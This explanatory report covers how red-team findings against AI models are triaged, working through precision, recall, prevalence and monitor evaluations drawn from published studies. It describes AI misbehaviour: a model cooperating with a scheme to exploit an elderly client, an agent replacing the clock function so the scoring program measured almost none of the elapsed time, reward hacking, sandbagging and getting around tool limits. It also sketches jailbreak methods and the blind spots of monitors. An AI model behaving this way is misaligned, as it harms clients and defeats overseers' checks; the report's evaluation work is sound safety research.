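# Triage of AI red-team findings: precision, recall and human verification

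## What triage of red-team findings involves

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find its failures before others do. The term comes from cybersecurity and, before that, from war games in which a "red team" played the enemy. Before a developer releases a language model, people and automated attackers send it thousands of prompts. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of the prompts, the responses and any tools the model used. Usually, most transcripts show nothing wrong. Triage means picking out those that show a problem, early enough to affect the decision to release the model.

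Programs now do much of the first sorting. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found AI-powered scorers in over half of the evaluation tools among them, but no tool with explicit infrastructure for human scoring. An AI-powered scorer, or judge, is a classifier or a prompted language model that labels a transcript as a failure or not. A flag is a transcript that a judge has marked as a possible failure and that nobody has yet checked.

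### The path of one finding

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. A version of Anthropic's model Claude played the attacker. It started from 250 seed prompts (short written instructions for a scenario) and held thousands of simulated conversations with the models under test.

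Under one seed, the attacker had to test whether the target would try to preserve its goals. The attacker posed as a partner in a wealth-management firm and planted a memo that told staff to move clients into high-fee products. The target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read the memo and drew up a portfolio for a 68-year-old retired widow who had said volatility worried her. It put 55% of her money into equities, including triple-leveraged funds. The attack did not go as its designers intended, but it revealed a different failure when the target readily cooperated with a scheme to exploit a client.

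The judge, Claude Opus 4, scored the transcripts on behaviours such as cooperation with misuse and sycophancy, almost always without being shown the target's name. Such a score becomes a flag once someone sets a threshold above which transcripts should be reviewed. Bowman and colleagues then assessed the results using model-written summaries and manual review. Reading every transcript would have been impractical. They describe a typical transcript as about 6,000 words long, and the misuse scores are averages over about 1,250 conversations. At 250 words a minute, one person would need around 500 hours to read that many transcripts of typical length.

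So flags wait in a queue. OpenAI runs a comparable queue for misbehaviour that its employees notice, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays the news site Axios, the company discloses cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer. These cases are incidents rather than red-team flags, but both queues sort cases by the effort they need and set time limits for handling them.

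A reviewer takes each flag from the head of the queue and either rejects it or accepts it as a confirmed finding. Many are rejected. In the 2025 exercise, the judge often failed to track the consequences of the target's actions in complicated scenarios, and the transcripts that scored highest for deception and self-preservation turned out to be "convoluted but not acutely concerning" when read. The team published no numbers for those behaviours. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a cruder case in which an automated harness reported many successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), but manual inspection showed that most were refusals that happened to quote the harmful phrase.

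After a finding is confirmed, someone still has to decide what to do about it. The models in the 2025 exercise were already public, so there was no release decision to make, but later documents show what developers do at this point.

- **Fix it.** Anthropic's system card for its Fable 5 model, copied on the page *claude fable 5*, reports regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Updates to the instructions that the claude.ai product gives the model largely dealt with them, and Anthropic left the repair of the model itself to future training.
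- **Accept it.** In tests without production safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states this openly, and the company released the model.
- **Let it block release.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that the company held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

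### What counts as one finding

Bowman and colleagues offer each published excerpt, including the one about the widow's portfolio, as representative of a much larger set of similar observations. A failure mode is a distinct kind of failure, which may appear in many transcripts. A reviewer who confirms 300 transcripts of the same failure mode has found one thing to fix.

Developers who publish their findings tend to group them this way. One of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 covers 27 summaries in which a model inserted stray instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour it describes into four categories, one of which is using URL shorteners to get around limits in a web-fetching tool.

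A judge's recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured over transcripts or failure modes. Suppose 100 transcripts contain real failures. Eighty show the same failure mode, and the other 20 each show a different one. A judge that flags 70 of the 80 and nothing else has caught 70% of the failing transcripts but only one of the 21 failure modes.

A failure that turns up in 300 attempts is probably easier to trigger than one that turns up once, so counts of transcripts are useful. But they also depend on what the attackers chose to try. In a second experiment in the 2025 exercise, Claude flagged every attacker turn that had drawn a harmful output and scored the harm, and the team added up the scores within each category. The attacker in these runs tried several related strategies for one goal. To get lock-picking advice, for example, it tried reverse psychology and then an invented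 video game. A category's total can therefore rise because the attacker persisted as well as because the model is weak there. Bowman and colleagues warn that absolute scores in their main experiment mean little because they depend so heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of seeds.

Triage also depends on what counts as a failure. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that red-teaming had no agreed best practices, and the centre's account lists the meaning of "breaking" a model among the open questions. Every figure below depends on the judge and the reviewer applying the same written definition.

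### Precision and recall in a batch of 10,000

Bowman and colleagues end by saying that they remain "uncertain about both their precision and their recall". To illustrate the two terms, suppose a red team produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain real failures, and a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check a flag. This assumes the reviewer works from a summary or goes straight to the suspect passage, because reading a 6,000-word transcript in full takes 24 minutes at 250 words a minute.

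The judge's label on any transcript has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a real failure that the judge flags, and a false positive is a harmless transcript that it flags. A false negative is a real failure that it passes over. A true negative is a harmless transcript that it rightly leaves alone. Four rates follow from these counts:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real failures.
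- **Recall**, also known as sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all transcripts that are real failures, here 1%.

The red team can run its judge at a loose threshold, which flags anything mildly suspicious, or at a strict one.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
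|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 70 |
| False positives | 495 | 99 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| True negatives | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Flags to check | 585 | 169 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 41.4% |
| Checking time | 97.5 hours | 28.2 hours |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the judge flags, but it is easy to misread as the share of flags that are wrong. At the loose threshold, the judge flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless transcripts, or 495. Because there are so many harmless transcripts, these false positives make up 85% of the judge's 585 flags.

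The same arithmetic distorts any headline figure calculated without human review. Red-team reports often give the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. For this batch it would be 5.85% at the loose threshold and 1.69% at the strict one, while the true share of successful attempts is 1%.

### How prevalence changes precision

Precision depends on the batch as well as on the judge. With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

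precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The calculation is easier to remember in odds. Before the judge runs, the odds that a transcript is a real failure are 1 to 99. Among flagged transcripts, they are *r*/*f* to 99. For the loose threshold, *r*/*f* is 0.90/0.05, or 18, so the odds are 18 to 99 and the precision is 15.4%. For the strict threshold, *r*/*f* is 70, so the odds are 70 to 99 and the precision is 41.4%. *Agentic Security* treats this ratio, the positive likelihood ratio, as the one quantity that determines how far to trust a positive verdict. That holds when comparing judges on the same batch, but across batches precision also depends on the starting odds.

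If the prevalence falls to 0.1%, the 10,000 transcripts contain only 10 real failures. With the same loose threshold, the same judge flags 9 of them, along with about 500 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts, so precision drops to about 1.8%. The reviewers' workload only falls from 97.5 hours to about 85. Assuming they make no mistakes, they now spend more than nine hours checking for each real failure they confirm, up from 65 minutes.

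Each round of successful fixes lowers the prevalence of failures in the next batch, so false alarms make up a larger share of the queue even though the judge hasn't changed. The formula may underestimate this effect because it holds recall fixed, and the failures that remain after several rounds could well be the ones the judge is most likely to miss.

Precision also rises when failures are common, so a judge looks better when developers test it on a sample rich in failures. *AMT-X* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, reports a pilot in which its judge had recall of about 95%, precision of about 79% and a false-positive rate of about 36% on 34 human-labelled items. It presents the pilot only as a sanity check. The figures are consistent with a sample of 20 failures and 14 harmless responses. In the invented batch, with its 1% prevalence, a judge with the same recall and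 false-positive rate would flag 95 real failures and 3,564 harmless transcripts, for a precision of 2.6%. Without the prevalence behind it, a precision figure gives reviewers little idea of what share of their queue will be real failures.

### Three losses that multiply

Recall in the table covers only the judge. Before release, a developer wants to know the end-to-end recall, which is the share of the model's real failure modes that the red team provokes, the judge flags and a reviewer confirms. A failure mode can be missed at any of these steps.

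A weakness may never appear in a transcript if no attack provoked it. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none.

A defect may appear and go unflagged. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge monitoring a food-ordering agent missed most of the defect patterns that human reviewers found.

A review can also reject a real problem that the judge flagged. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of automated searches for software vulnerabilities, examined 645 findings that its full model-run review had rejected but a shorter review would have kept; 70 of them were strict matches to real flaws. Human reviewers make this mistake too. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human checker treated certain file edits as immaterial although the written rubric explicitly counted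 them as failures.

Because each stage works only on what the previous one passed along, the shares multiply:

end-to-end recall = share provoked × share of those flagged × share of those confirmed

Suppose the attacks provoke half of the model's failure modes, the judge flags 90% of those, and reviewers confirm 90% of the real failures they see. End-to-end recall is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%. A perfect judge would raise it only to 45%, while attacks that provoked 80% of the failure modes would raise it to about 65% with the same judge and reviewers.

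These are shares of failure modes, whereas the recall figures in the table are shares of transcripts, so the two can't be compared directly. A failure mode that appears in five transcripts can be caught in any of them. If the judge's misses were independent, the strict threshold would miss all five only 0.3⁵ of the time, or about one case in 400. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misses a subtle failure once will probably miss near-copies of it for the same reason. The true figure therefore lies between one in 400 and the 30% that applies to a single transcript.

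The losses also differ in how easy they are to find later. A second reviewer can find a wrongly rejected flag in the review log. An unflagged failure is still on disk, but among the 9,000 or so other transcripts that nobody read. A failure mode that no attack provoked has left no record.

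## Which metric to use at each step

Before a model is released, a red team has to decide which transcripts the judge should flag, which flags reviewers should read first, when reviewers can stop reading, and whether the confirmed findings should delay the release. No single metric is enough for all four decisions, and some of the most widely reported metrics don't help with any of them.

### From the first screen to the release decision

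Recall matters most at the first screen, because it determines which transcripts a person might read, but only for flags that someone has time to check. Suppose the reviewers of the invented batch have 60 hours, enough for 360 flags at 10 minutes each, and recognise every real failure they see. The loose threshold produces 585 flags, which include 90 of the 100 failures. If the reviewers checked 360 of those flags at random, they would find about 55 failures. With the strict threshold, they would check all 169 flags in 28.2 hours and find 70 failures, with almost 32 hours left over.

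They would do better to read the 169 strict flags first and then start on the 416 flags that only the loose threshold adds. Those 416 contain 20 failures, so the 191 they have time for would yield about nine more, for a total of 79. Recall within the review budget is the share of real failures that reviewers can reach in the time they have. For this one judge, it is 55%, 70% or 79%, depending on the threshold and the reading order. This team doesn't have time to reach the loose threshold's 90% recall.

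Once the flags are in a queue, the useful metric is precision at *k*, the share of real failures among the first *k* flags. It is 41.4% for the first 169, which are the flags from the strict threshold. A looser threshold adds 416 flags, of which 20 are real failures, so its marginal precision (the precision of the added flags alone) is 4.8%. The loose threshold's overall precision of 15.4% averages over both groups, so it doesn't show how few failures the added flags contain. Reviewers spend 24 minutes per failure found among the strict flags and about three and a half hours per failure among the added ones. Whether the extra review time is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed failure would be.

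Transcript counts matter much less for the release decision. The people deciding need a list of the confirmed severe failure modes and an upper bound on how many the process could have missed. An empty list is weak evidence that there are no severe failure modes if the screen would have missed half of them.

| Decision | Metric | In the invented batch |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set the first screen | Recall within the review budget | 79% in 60 hours, with the strict flags first |
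| Which flags to read first | Precision at *k* | 41.4% for the first 169 |
| Whether to read further | Marginal precision | 4.8% for the next 416 |
| Whether to release | Confirmed severe failure modes, with an upper bound on those missed | Transcript counts alone do not give this |
| Whether one model resists the same attacks better than another | Attack success rate, corrected for the judge's errors | 1%, against 5.85% (loose) or 1.69% (strict) uncorrected |

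### Accuracy and F-scores

Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that the judge labels correctly. In the invented batch, it is 95% at the loose threshold and 98.7% at the strict one. A judge that flagged nothing would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 harmless transcripts. When failures are this rare, accuracy mostly measures how seldom the judge flags a transcript.

The F-score avoids this problem by leaving out the true negatives. It combines precision and recall into one number:

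F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the formula gives F1, which weights precision and recall equally. F1 is 0.26 at the loose threshold and 0.52 at the strict one, so a team that maximised it would choose the threshold that misses 30 failures instead of 10. A larger β gives recall more weight, and people often use F2 when they care more about misses. But F2 is also higher at the strict threshold (0.62 against 0.46). The loose threshold has the higher score only when β exceeds about 3.6.

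β² does not measure how bad a missed failure is relative to a false positive, even though each miss counts β² times as much in the denominator of the F-score when the formula is written in counts. Suppose a team thinks that missing one failure is as bad as checking 15 false positives, and sets β² to 15. The F-score is then slightly higher at the loose threshold (0.69 against 0.67). But the weighted sum of errors is 645 at the loose threshold (10 misses at 15 each, plus 495 false positives) and 549 at the strict one, so the strict threshold is better by the team's own weighting. The two methods disagree because the F-score is a ratio, and the number of true positives affects both its numerator and its denominator.

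An F-score is also hard to interpret without the score for flagging everything. In *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis*, Ni, Sabino and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out the exploitable cases among reports from a security-analysis tool. Their best model had an F1 of 0.915. Labelling every report exploitable saves no work, but it scored 0.841 because 137 of the 189 test reports were exploitable. When they reweighted the test set to have four benign reports for each exploitable one, the model's F1 fell to 0.62, although its recall had not changed, and the score for flagging everything fell to 0.33. The model's lead over flagging everything therefore grew from about 0.07 to 0.29, even though its own F1 fell.

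### Why a high AUROC can go with a useless queue

Most judges can give a score instead of a yes or no, and each threshold on that score has its own recall and false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless transcript, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 on average if the judge scores at random, and 1 if every failure scores higher than every harmless transcript.

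The two thresholds in the invented batch are two points on such a curve. Joining them to each other and to the corners with straight lines gives a high AUROC, about 0.94, which means that a harmless transcript outscores a failure about 6% of the time. But with 9,900 harmless transcripts, a failure has on average about 600 of them ahead of it in the queue. A few badly ranked failures account for most of that average, since the 70 failures above the strict threshold have at most 99 harmless transcripts ahead of them. AUROC doesn't distinguish between a few badly ranked failures and many moderately ranked ones that give the same average. About 0.90 of the 0.94 comes from the part of the curve beyond the loose threshold, which these reviewers will never reach.

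Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on prevalence, so the tenfold drop in prevalence that cut the loose queue's precision to 1.8% would leave the AUROC at 0.94.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold loosens, and it shows the effect of prevalence. The invented judge's two thresholds are again two points on the curve, and precision drops to 1% once the judge flags everything. Random ordering would give a flat line at the prevalence. Average precision summarises the curve by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adding up the results. Average precision is a better guide to a queue than AUROC, but it only holds for batches with a similar prevalence. On the test set of Ni and colleagues, the flat line for random ordering would be at 72.5%.

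### What published detection results imply for a queue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a dataset called MALT in October 2025 to check its own automated monitors. It has 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The monitors looked for reward hacking, where a model gets around a task's constraints or scoring instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. A monitor read each transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR compared the scores with the labels on the manually reviewed part of the dataset.

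The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that was roughly the share of runs its staff could review during an evaluation, so these figures approximate recall within a review budget.

In a batch of 10,000 transcripts where 1% contain reward hacking, a monitor with 87% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 87 of the 100 cases along with 495 harmless transcripts, for a precision of 14.9%. For sandbagging, at the same prevalence and false positive rate, the precision would be 13.6%. MALT has 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 1,014 reviewed benign runs, and on that mixture the reward-hacking monitor's precision would be about 64%. METR warns that the frequency of labels in MALT is not a meaningful estimate of how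 often these behaviours occur.

The monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. Such scores can separate flags from non-flags, but they leave many flags tied at the top, so reviewers need another way to decide which to read first. The monitors also gave a 0 to some runs they should have flagged. In one, an agent replaced the clock function so that the scoring program measured only a thousandth of the time that had passed. Because the monitor scored this run 0, only a threshold that flagged every run would have caught it.

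Real performance could be worse than these figures, because most of the sandbagging examples came from a model that METR had instructed to sandbag, and the examples were often obvious. It could also be better, since METR put little effort into the monitors' prompts and newer models are available. But even a better monitor would need a far lower false-positive rate for most of its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence. With 87% recall, that rate would have to be below 0.9%.

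A year later, the larger *RH-Detect* comparison (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) put eleven public datasets on reward hacking into a common format. It tested six off-the-shelf models as detectors on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC at 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 0.960. Both had an accuracy above 93% at a common threshold.

About half of the test items were reward hacks, so neither figure describes a queue in which failures are rare. The accuracies and the class mix imply that both models caught roughly 90% of the hacks. Their false-positive rates were 3.5% for Qwen and 2.2% for Gemini. At 1% prevalence, precision would be about 21% for Qwen and 29% for Gemini, so Gemini's queue would contain fewer false positives despite its slightly lower AUROC. Some of this difference comes from where the shared threshold fell in each model's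 scores. A review team can adjust the threshold, which does not affect AUROC. At the same threshold, GPT-5 Nano had a false-positive rate of 35.3%, so its precision at 1% prevalence would be 2.8% even if it had caught every hack.

Pooling the datasets also hid weaker performance on MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The four strongest models that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, and their recall on hacks was about 25 to 28 percentage points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in several ways, so transcript length or tool use may not be the cause. Still, a team that red-teams agents should give more weight to results from agent transcripts than to the pooled score.

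### Ranking under a fixed precision or budget

Two studies of software vulnerabilities tested rankings in a way that is closer to how reviewers use them. The candidates in these studies are pieces of code, and a reviewer can often settle a case by crashing the program or running an exploit. In red-teaming, a language model may fail on one attempt and behave well on the next, and whether an output is harmful can be a matter of judgement. The studies' measurement methods therefore apply to red-teaming better than their numerical results do.

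Ni and colleagues worked with reports about packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. They first fixed the precision at 80%, because earlier surveys suggested that developers prefer tools at least that precise. At that precision their best model had a recall of 99.2%, but it would save reviewers little work. Reading every report would already have given a precision of 72.5%, and these figures imply that reviewers using the model would still have to read about 170 of the 189 reports.

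Their second test, which is more informative, used 119 reports that the analysis tool could not confirm by itself, of which 67 were exploitable. To find 90% of the exploitable reports, a reviewer would need 74 inspections following the model's ranking, an expected 107 in random order and 61 with a perfect ranking. The model therefore saved 33 of the 46 inspections that a perfect ranking would have saved. A red team can make the same comparison on any batch it has fully labelled. Ranking can save many more checks when failures are rare, as in the invented batch, where reaching 70 failures takes 169 checks in the judge's order, about 7,000 in random order and 70 in a perfect one.

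In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to rank functions in C and C++ programs by how likely they were to contain a memory error. When they weighted their data to one real bug per 200 candidates, which is closer to the prevalence in a red-team batch, precision among the top 25 was 9.2%. That is about 18 times better than random order, but roughly nine in ten of the functions a reviewer reads are still false alarms. The estimate is biased because the same model had chosen which functions people read and labelled.

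The model's scores were more useful for ranking functions than for deciding which were vulnerable. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model caught 15% of the vulnerable functions in a test set, with a false-positive rate of 6%. With different serving software, those figures rose to 20% and 7%, although the AUROC stayed at 0.73. In another test, rounding the threshold excluded two of eight known bugs without warning. A red team therefore has reason to recheck its threshold whenever the judge's set-up changes, even if the ranking seems stable.

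They also measured recall within a budget, using 75 publicly known vulnerabilities in projects where they had made no findings of their own. A reviewer who checked 25 functions per project would reach 16 of the 75, compared with an expected 11.1 in random order. The ranking model caused only a small part of the loss. Simple pattern-matching programs chose which functions to pass to it, and after limits on the number per project, only 18 of the 75 vulnerabilities reached the model. It ranked 16 of those 18 in the top 25. Recall is 89% for the ranking step alone but 21% for the whole process, and the 21% figure is the relevant one for release.

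The model seemed to do far better on queues from De Wachter and colleagues' own bug-hunting campaign, with 24 confirmed findings in the top 10 places of their queues against 3.2 expected at random. De Wachter and colleagues call this 7.5-fold gain an upper bound because they had selected queues that contained a confirmed finding, and reviewers had read those queues from the top in the model's order. A red team that estimates its judge's recall from confirmed findings alone has the same problem, because the estimate leaves out failures that nobody read.

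### Severity and duplicates

Precision at *k* treats every real failure as equally important, so a judge could score well by putting trivial failures at the top. Severity weighting corrects for this by multiplying the probability that a flag is real by a weight for how bad the failure would be. A flag with a 40% chance of being a minor failure (weight 1) gets a priority of 0.4. One with a 5% chance of being a severe failure (weight 20) gets 1.0, so reviewers read it first.

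A judge's score is often not a usable probability. In one evaluation that De Wachter and colleagues describe, a model's average stated probability was 0.35 when the true rate was 0.005. Overstating every case by the same factor would not change their order, but there is little reason to expect the error to be that uniform. A safer method is to sort flags into a few severity bands and use the judge's score only to order them within each band. Reviewers can then reserve some of their time for each band, so that a long list of doubtful severe flags doesn't take up all of it. The severity of an unchecked flag is also a guess, so reviewers should rate it again once they have confirmed the finding.

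The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a published scale of this kind for software flaws. Version 3.1 scores a flaw from 0 to 10 and has four bands above zero: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). De Wachter and colleagues used it to rate 187 confirmed findings by their worst-case impact. They rated 12 critical, 148 high, 23 medium and 4 low. A second rater, working blind, agreed on all 20 findings in a sample. Even if the ratings were consistent, a scale that puts 86% of findings in the top two bands doesn't help much in choosing between them. Rating by worst case tends to produce this clustering, and it can also assign a finding more harm than anyone has demonstrated.

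CVSS has no obvious way to score a failure like the risky portfolio that GPT-4.1 drew up for the retired widow. A red team testing a language model needs its own written severity bands, with an example for each, based on factors such as how much harm the output would enable and how easily someone could reproduce it. Public datasets offer limited help so far. RH-Detect labels items only as reward hacking or clean, and its makers list the lack of severity labels as a limitation for triage.

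Weighted totals can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose 5 of the 100 failures are severe, with a weight of 10, and 95 are minor, with a weight of 1. A judge that caught every minor failure and no severe ones would have a severity-weighted recall of 66%. For release, it is better to report recall separately for each severity band.

Duplicates also distort precision at *k*. If the first 10 flags are all real but show the same failure mode, precision at 10 is 100%, yet the developer learns of only one problem. If only four of the 10 are real but each shows a different failure mode, the developer learns of four problems, even though precision is 40%. A team should therefore merge likely duplicates before review and count distinct failure modes among the top *k* as well as real flags.

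De Wachter and colleagues did this for their queues, where 91 entries corresponded to 78 distinct findings. In a smaller test, 15 faulty functions belonged to 8 bugs. They counted a bug as caught if at least one of its functions passed the filter. The same rule suits failure modes, since one confirmed transcript is enough to start work on a fix.

Merging can hide real failures, because two transcripts can look alike but fail for different reasons. A reviewer who rejects the one example shown may then dismiss the whole group, including the real failures in it. Checking two or three transcripts from each large group, chosen to be as different as possible, reduces this risk and adds little work. The merged entry should still record how many transcripts it covers.

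### What attack success rate can and cannot do

Attack success rate measures a whole batch. It can help compare two models, or one model before and after a fix, if the attacks and the judge stay the same and someone corrects for the judge's errors. It can't be used to order a queue, because it doesn't distinguish between individual flags. Of two batches with the same 1% rate, one might contain 100 copies of a minor failure and the other 100 different severe failures.

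The rate also depends on how the pipeline records outputs that the judge cannot score. Some pipelines record them as failed attacks. *Agentic Security* argues that this biases every later figure, and that the bias comes from the most evasive and most severe responses. Suppose the judge returns no verdict on 50 of the 10,000 transcripts, and 10 of those are real failures. Recording all 50 as failed attacks lowers the attack success rate and keeps the 10 failures out of the queue. Reading the 50 transcripts takes a little over eight hours at the usual 10 minutes each. Their precision of 20% is about four times that of the extra flags from the loose threshold, so reviewers should read them first.

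## Measuring how often the automated judge is right

A real team has to estimate its judge's error rates, which were given in the invented example. To do this, the team has people label a sample of transcripts and compares their labels with the judge's. The estimates hold only for transcripts like those in the sample, and a new attack or target model can easily produce a different kind.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

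The sample should cover every attack type, target model and harm category in the batch. It also has to include transcripts that the judge did not flag, because the judge's recall can't be estimated from labels on flagged transcripts alone.

Labellers should work from the written definition of a failure, without seeing the judge's verdict, score or explanation. If they see the verdict, some will defer to it, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts in random order helps to keep the verdict hidden. The team needs to settle the judge's prompt and threshold before labelling starts. If the team changes either in response to the labels, it needs fresh labels to measure the new version.

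When failures are rare, a random sample contains too few of them. Of 600 transcripts drawn at random from the invented batch, only about six would be failures. The team can instead sample flagged transcripts at a higher rate, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it labels 200 of the 585 transcripts flagged at the loose threshold and 400 of the 9,415 unflagged ones, and finds 31 failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw counts give a recall of 31/32, or 97%. But each labelled flagged transcript stands for about 2.9 in the batch, and each labelled unflagged one for about 23.5. Weighting the counts accordingly gives about 91 failures flagged and 24 missed, for a recall of 79%.

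The judge's true recall at this threshold is 90%, so even the weighted estimate is far from correct. About two times in three, the 400 unflagged transcripts would contain no failures, and the estimate would be 100%. Sampling more heavily from transcripts that scored just below the threshold should find more missed failures, provided the team records the sampling weights. The team can also test the judge on failures from earlier rounds, but someone has already found those, so the judge will probably do better on them than on failures nobody has noticed.

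Each group's precision and recall need a confidence interval. If a judge catches 45 of 50 labelled failures, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. If it catches 9 of 10, the estimate is the same, but the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. These intervals assume that the transcripts are independent, and ten near-copies of one failure provide little more information than one copy. When Quan and colleagues compared reward-hacking detectors, they allowed for this with a clustered bootstrap, recalculating their results on many random resamples that kept items with the same prompt together. A red team could group its transcripts by seed prompt in the same way.

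Labeling accounts for almost all of the cost. Quan and colleagues put running one detector configuration at under $5, while 600 labels at 10 minutes each take 100 hours. A team can then cheaply reuse the labels to compare several judges.

### Groups that a pooled figure hides

Some harmless transcripts look much more like failures than others. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated record-keeping task in which an agent could raise its visible score without doing the work. Software replayed every run to establish what the agent had done. The 60 runs included 14 attempts to game the score, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes.

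With one prompt, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. A different prompt removed all the false alarms, but the monitor then caught only 4 attempts. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 attempts with the second prompt and flagged one honest failure. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for Gemini's recall is 39% to 84%.

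In a larger test with 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes, the small monitor flagged the failures only modestly more often than the successes. This counts against the explanation that the results above might suggest, that the monitor was confusing failure with cheating. Kezendirane needed separate figures for the two groups to tell whether a monitor mistakes failure for cheating or raises false alarms fairly indiscriminately.

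Recall should also be measured separately for each type of failure. Kezendirane scripted an exploit that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent completed irrelevant extra orders to raise its completion rate. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the 5 runs in the original test and none of 25 in a repeat. The 8B monitor flagged all 25 when it had the full record of actions, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A team should therefore read some of the explanations behind correct flags, because a judge whose reasons are wrong may be less accurate on the next batch. Kezendirane's is a single-author study of a small simulated task, so its rates probably don't carry over to other settings.

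High overall agreement can also hide groups of cases on which judges agree much less. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut to a high score, and had two language-model judges decide which runs had cheated. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On one family of tasks, where the data contained nothing to learn, kappa fell to 0.52. One judge found cheating in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%. Two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree about 72% of the time, so the raw agreement of about 87% was only about 15 percentage points above chance.

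### When judges score attacked outputs

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of human-labelled responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges remain as accurate in red-teaming, where attacks distort the outputs, models differ in style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others.

They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite it repeatedly. GCG appends a string of characters chosen by optimisation, and GCG-REINFORCE adds a judge's score to that optimisation. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response a judge rates most likely to be harmful.

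The StrongREJECT judge screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of the responses it flagged. They used a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired outside labellers for the other 4,272. When the team checked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels, so a few of the judges' apparent errors will be labelling errors.

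The team then compared four other judges with the human labels: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. It used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better, at 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a figure caption.

Accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge overall. A better threshold would not have solved the problem, since JailJudge's AUROC on the Llama outputs ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. For several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels.

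The paper contradicts itself on how many of the labelled responses were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round for those counts. The counts are almost certainly right. According to the paper, the number of responses fell with each step from 1 to 5, and in that case the top three levels can hold at most 60% of them. About 22% were therefore harmful. (One passage also gives the total as 6,442, but both breakdowns add up to 6,642.)

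That 22% is StrongREJECT's precision on the responses the team chose to label. The team labeled at least 105 responses for every pairing of attack and model, so the figure is not the precision for any one attack. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the ranking of the attacks changed. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

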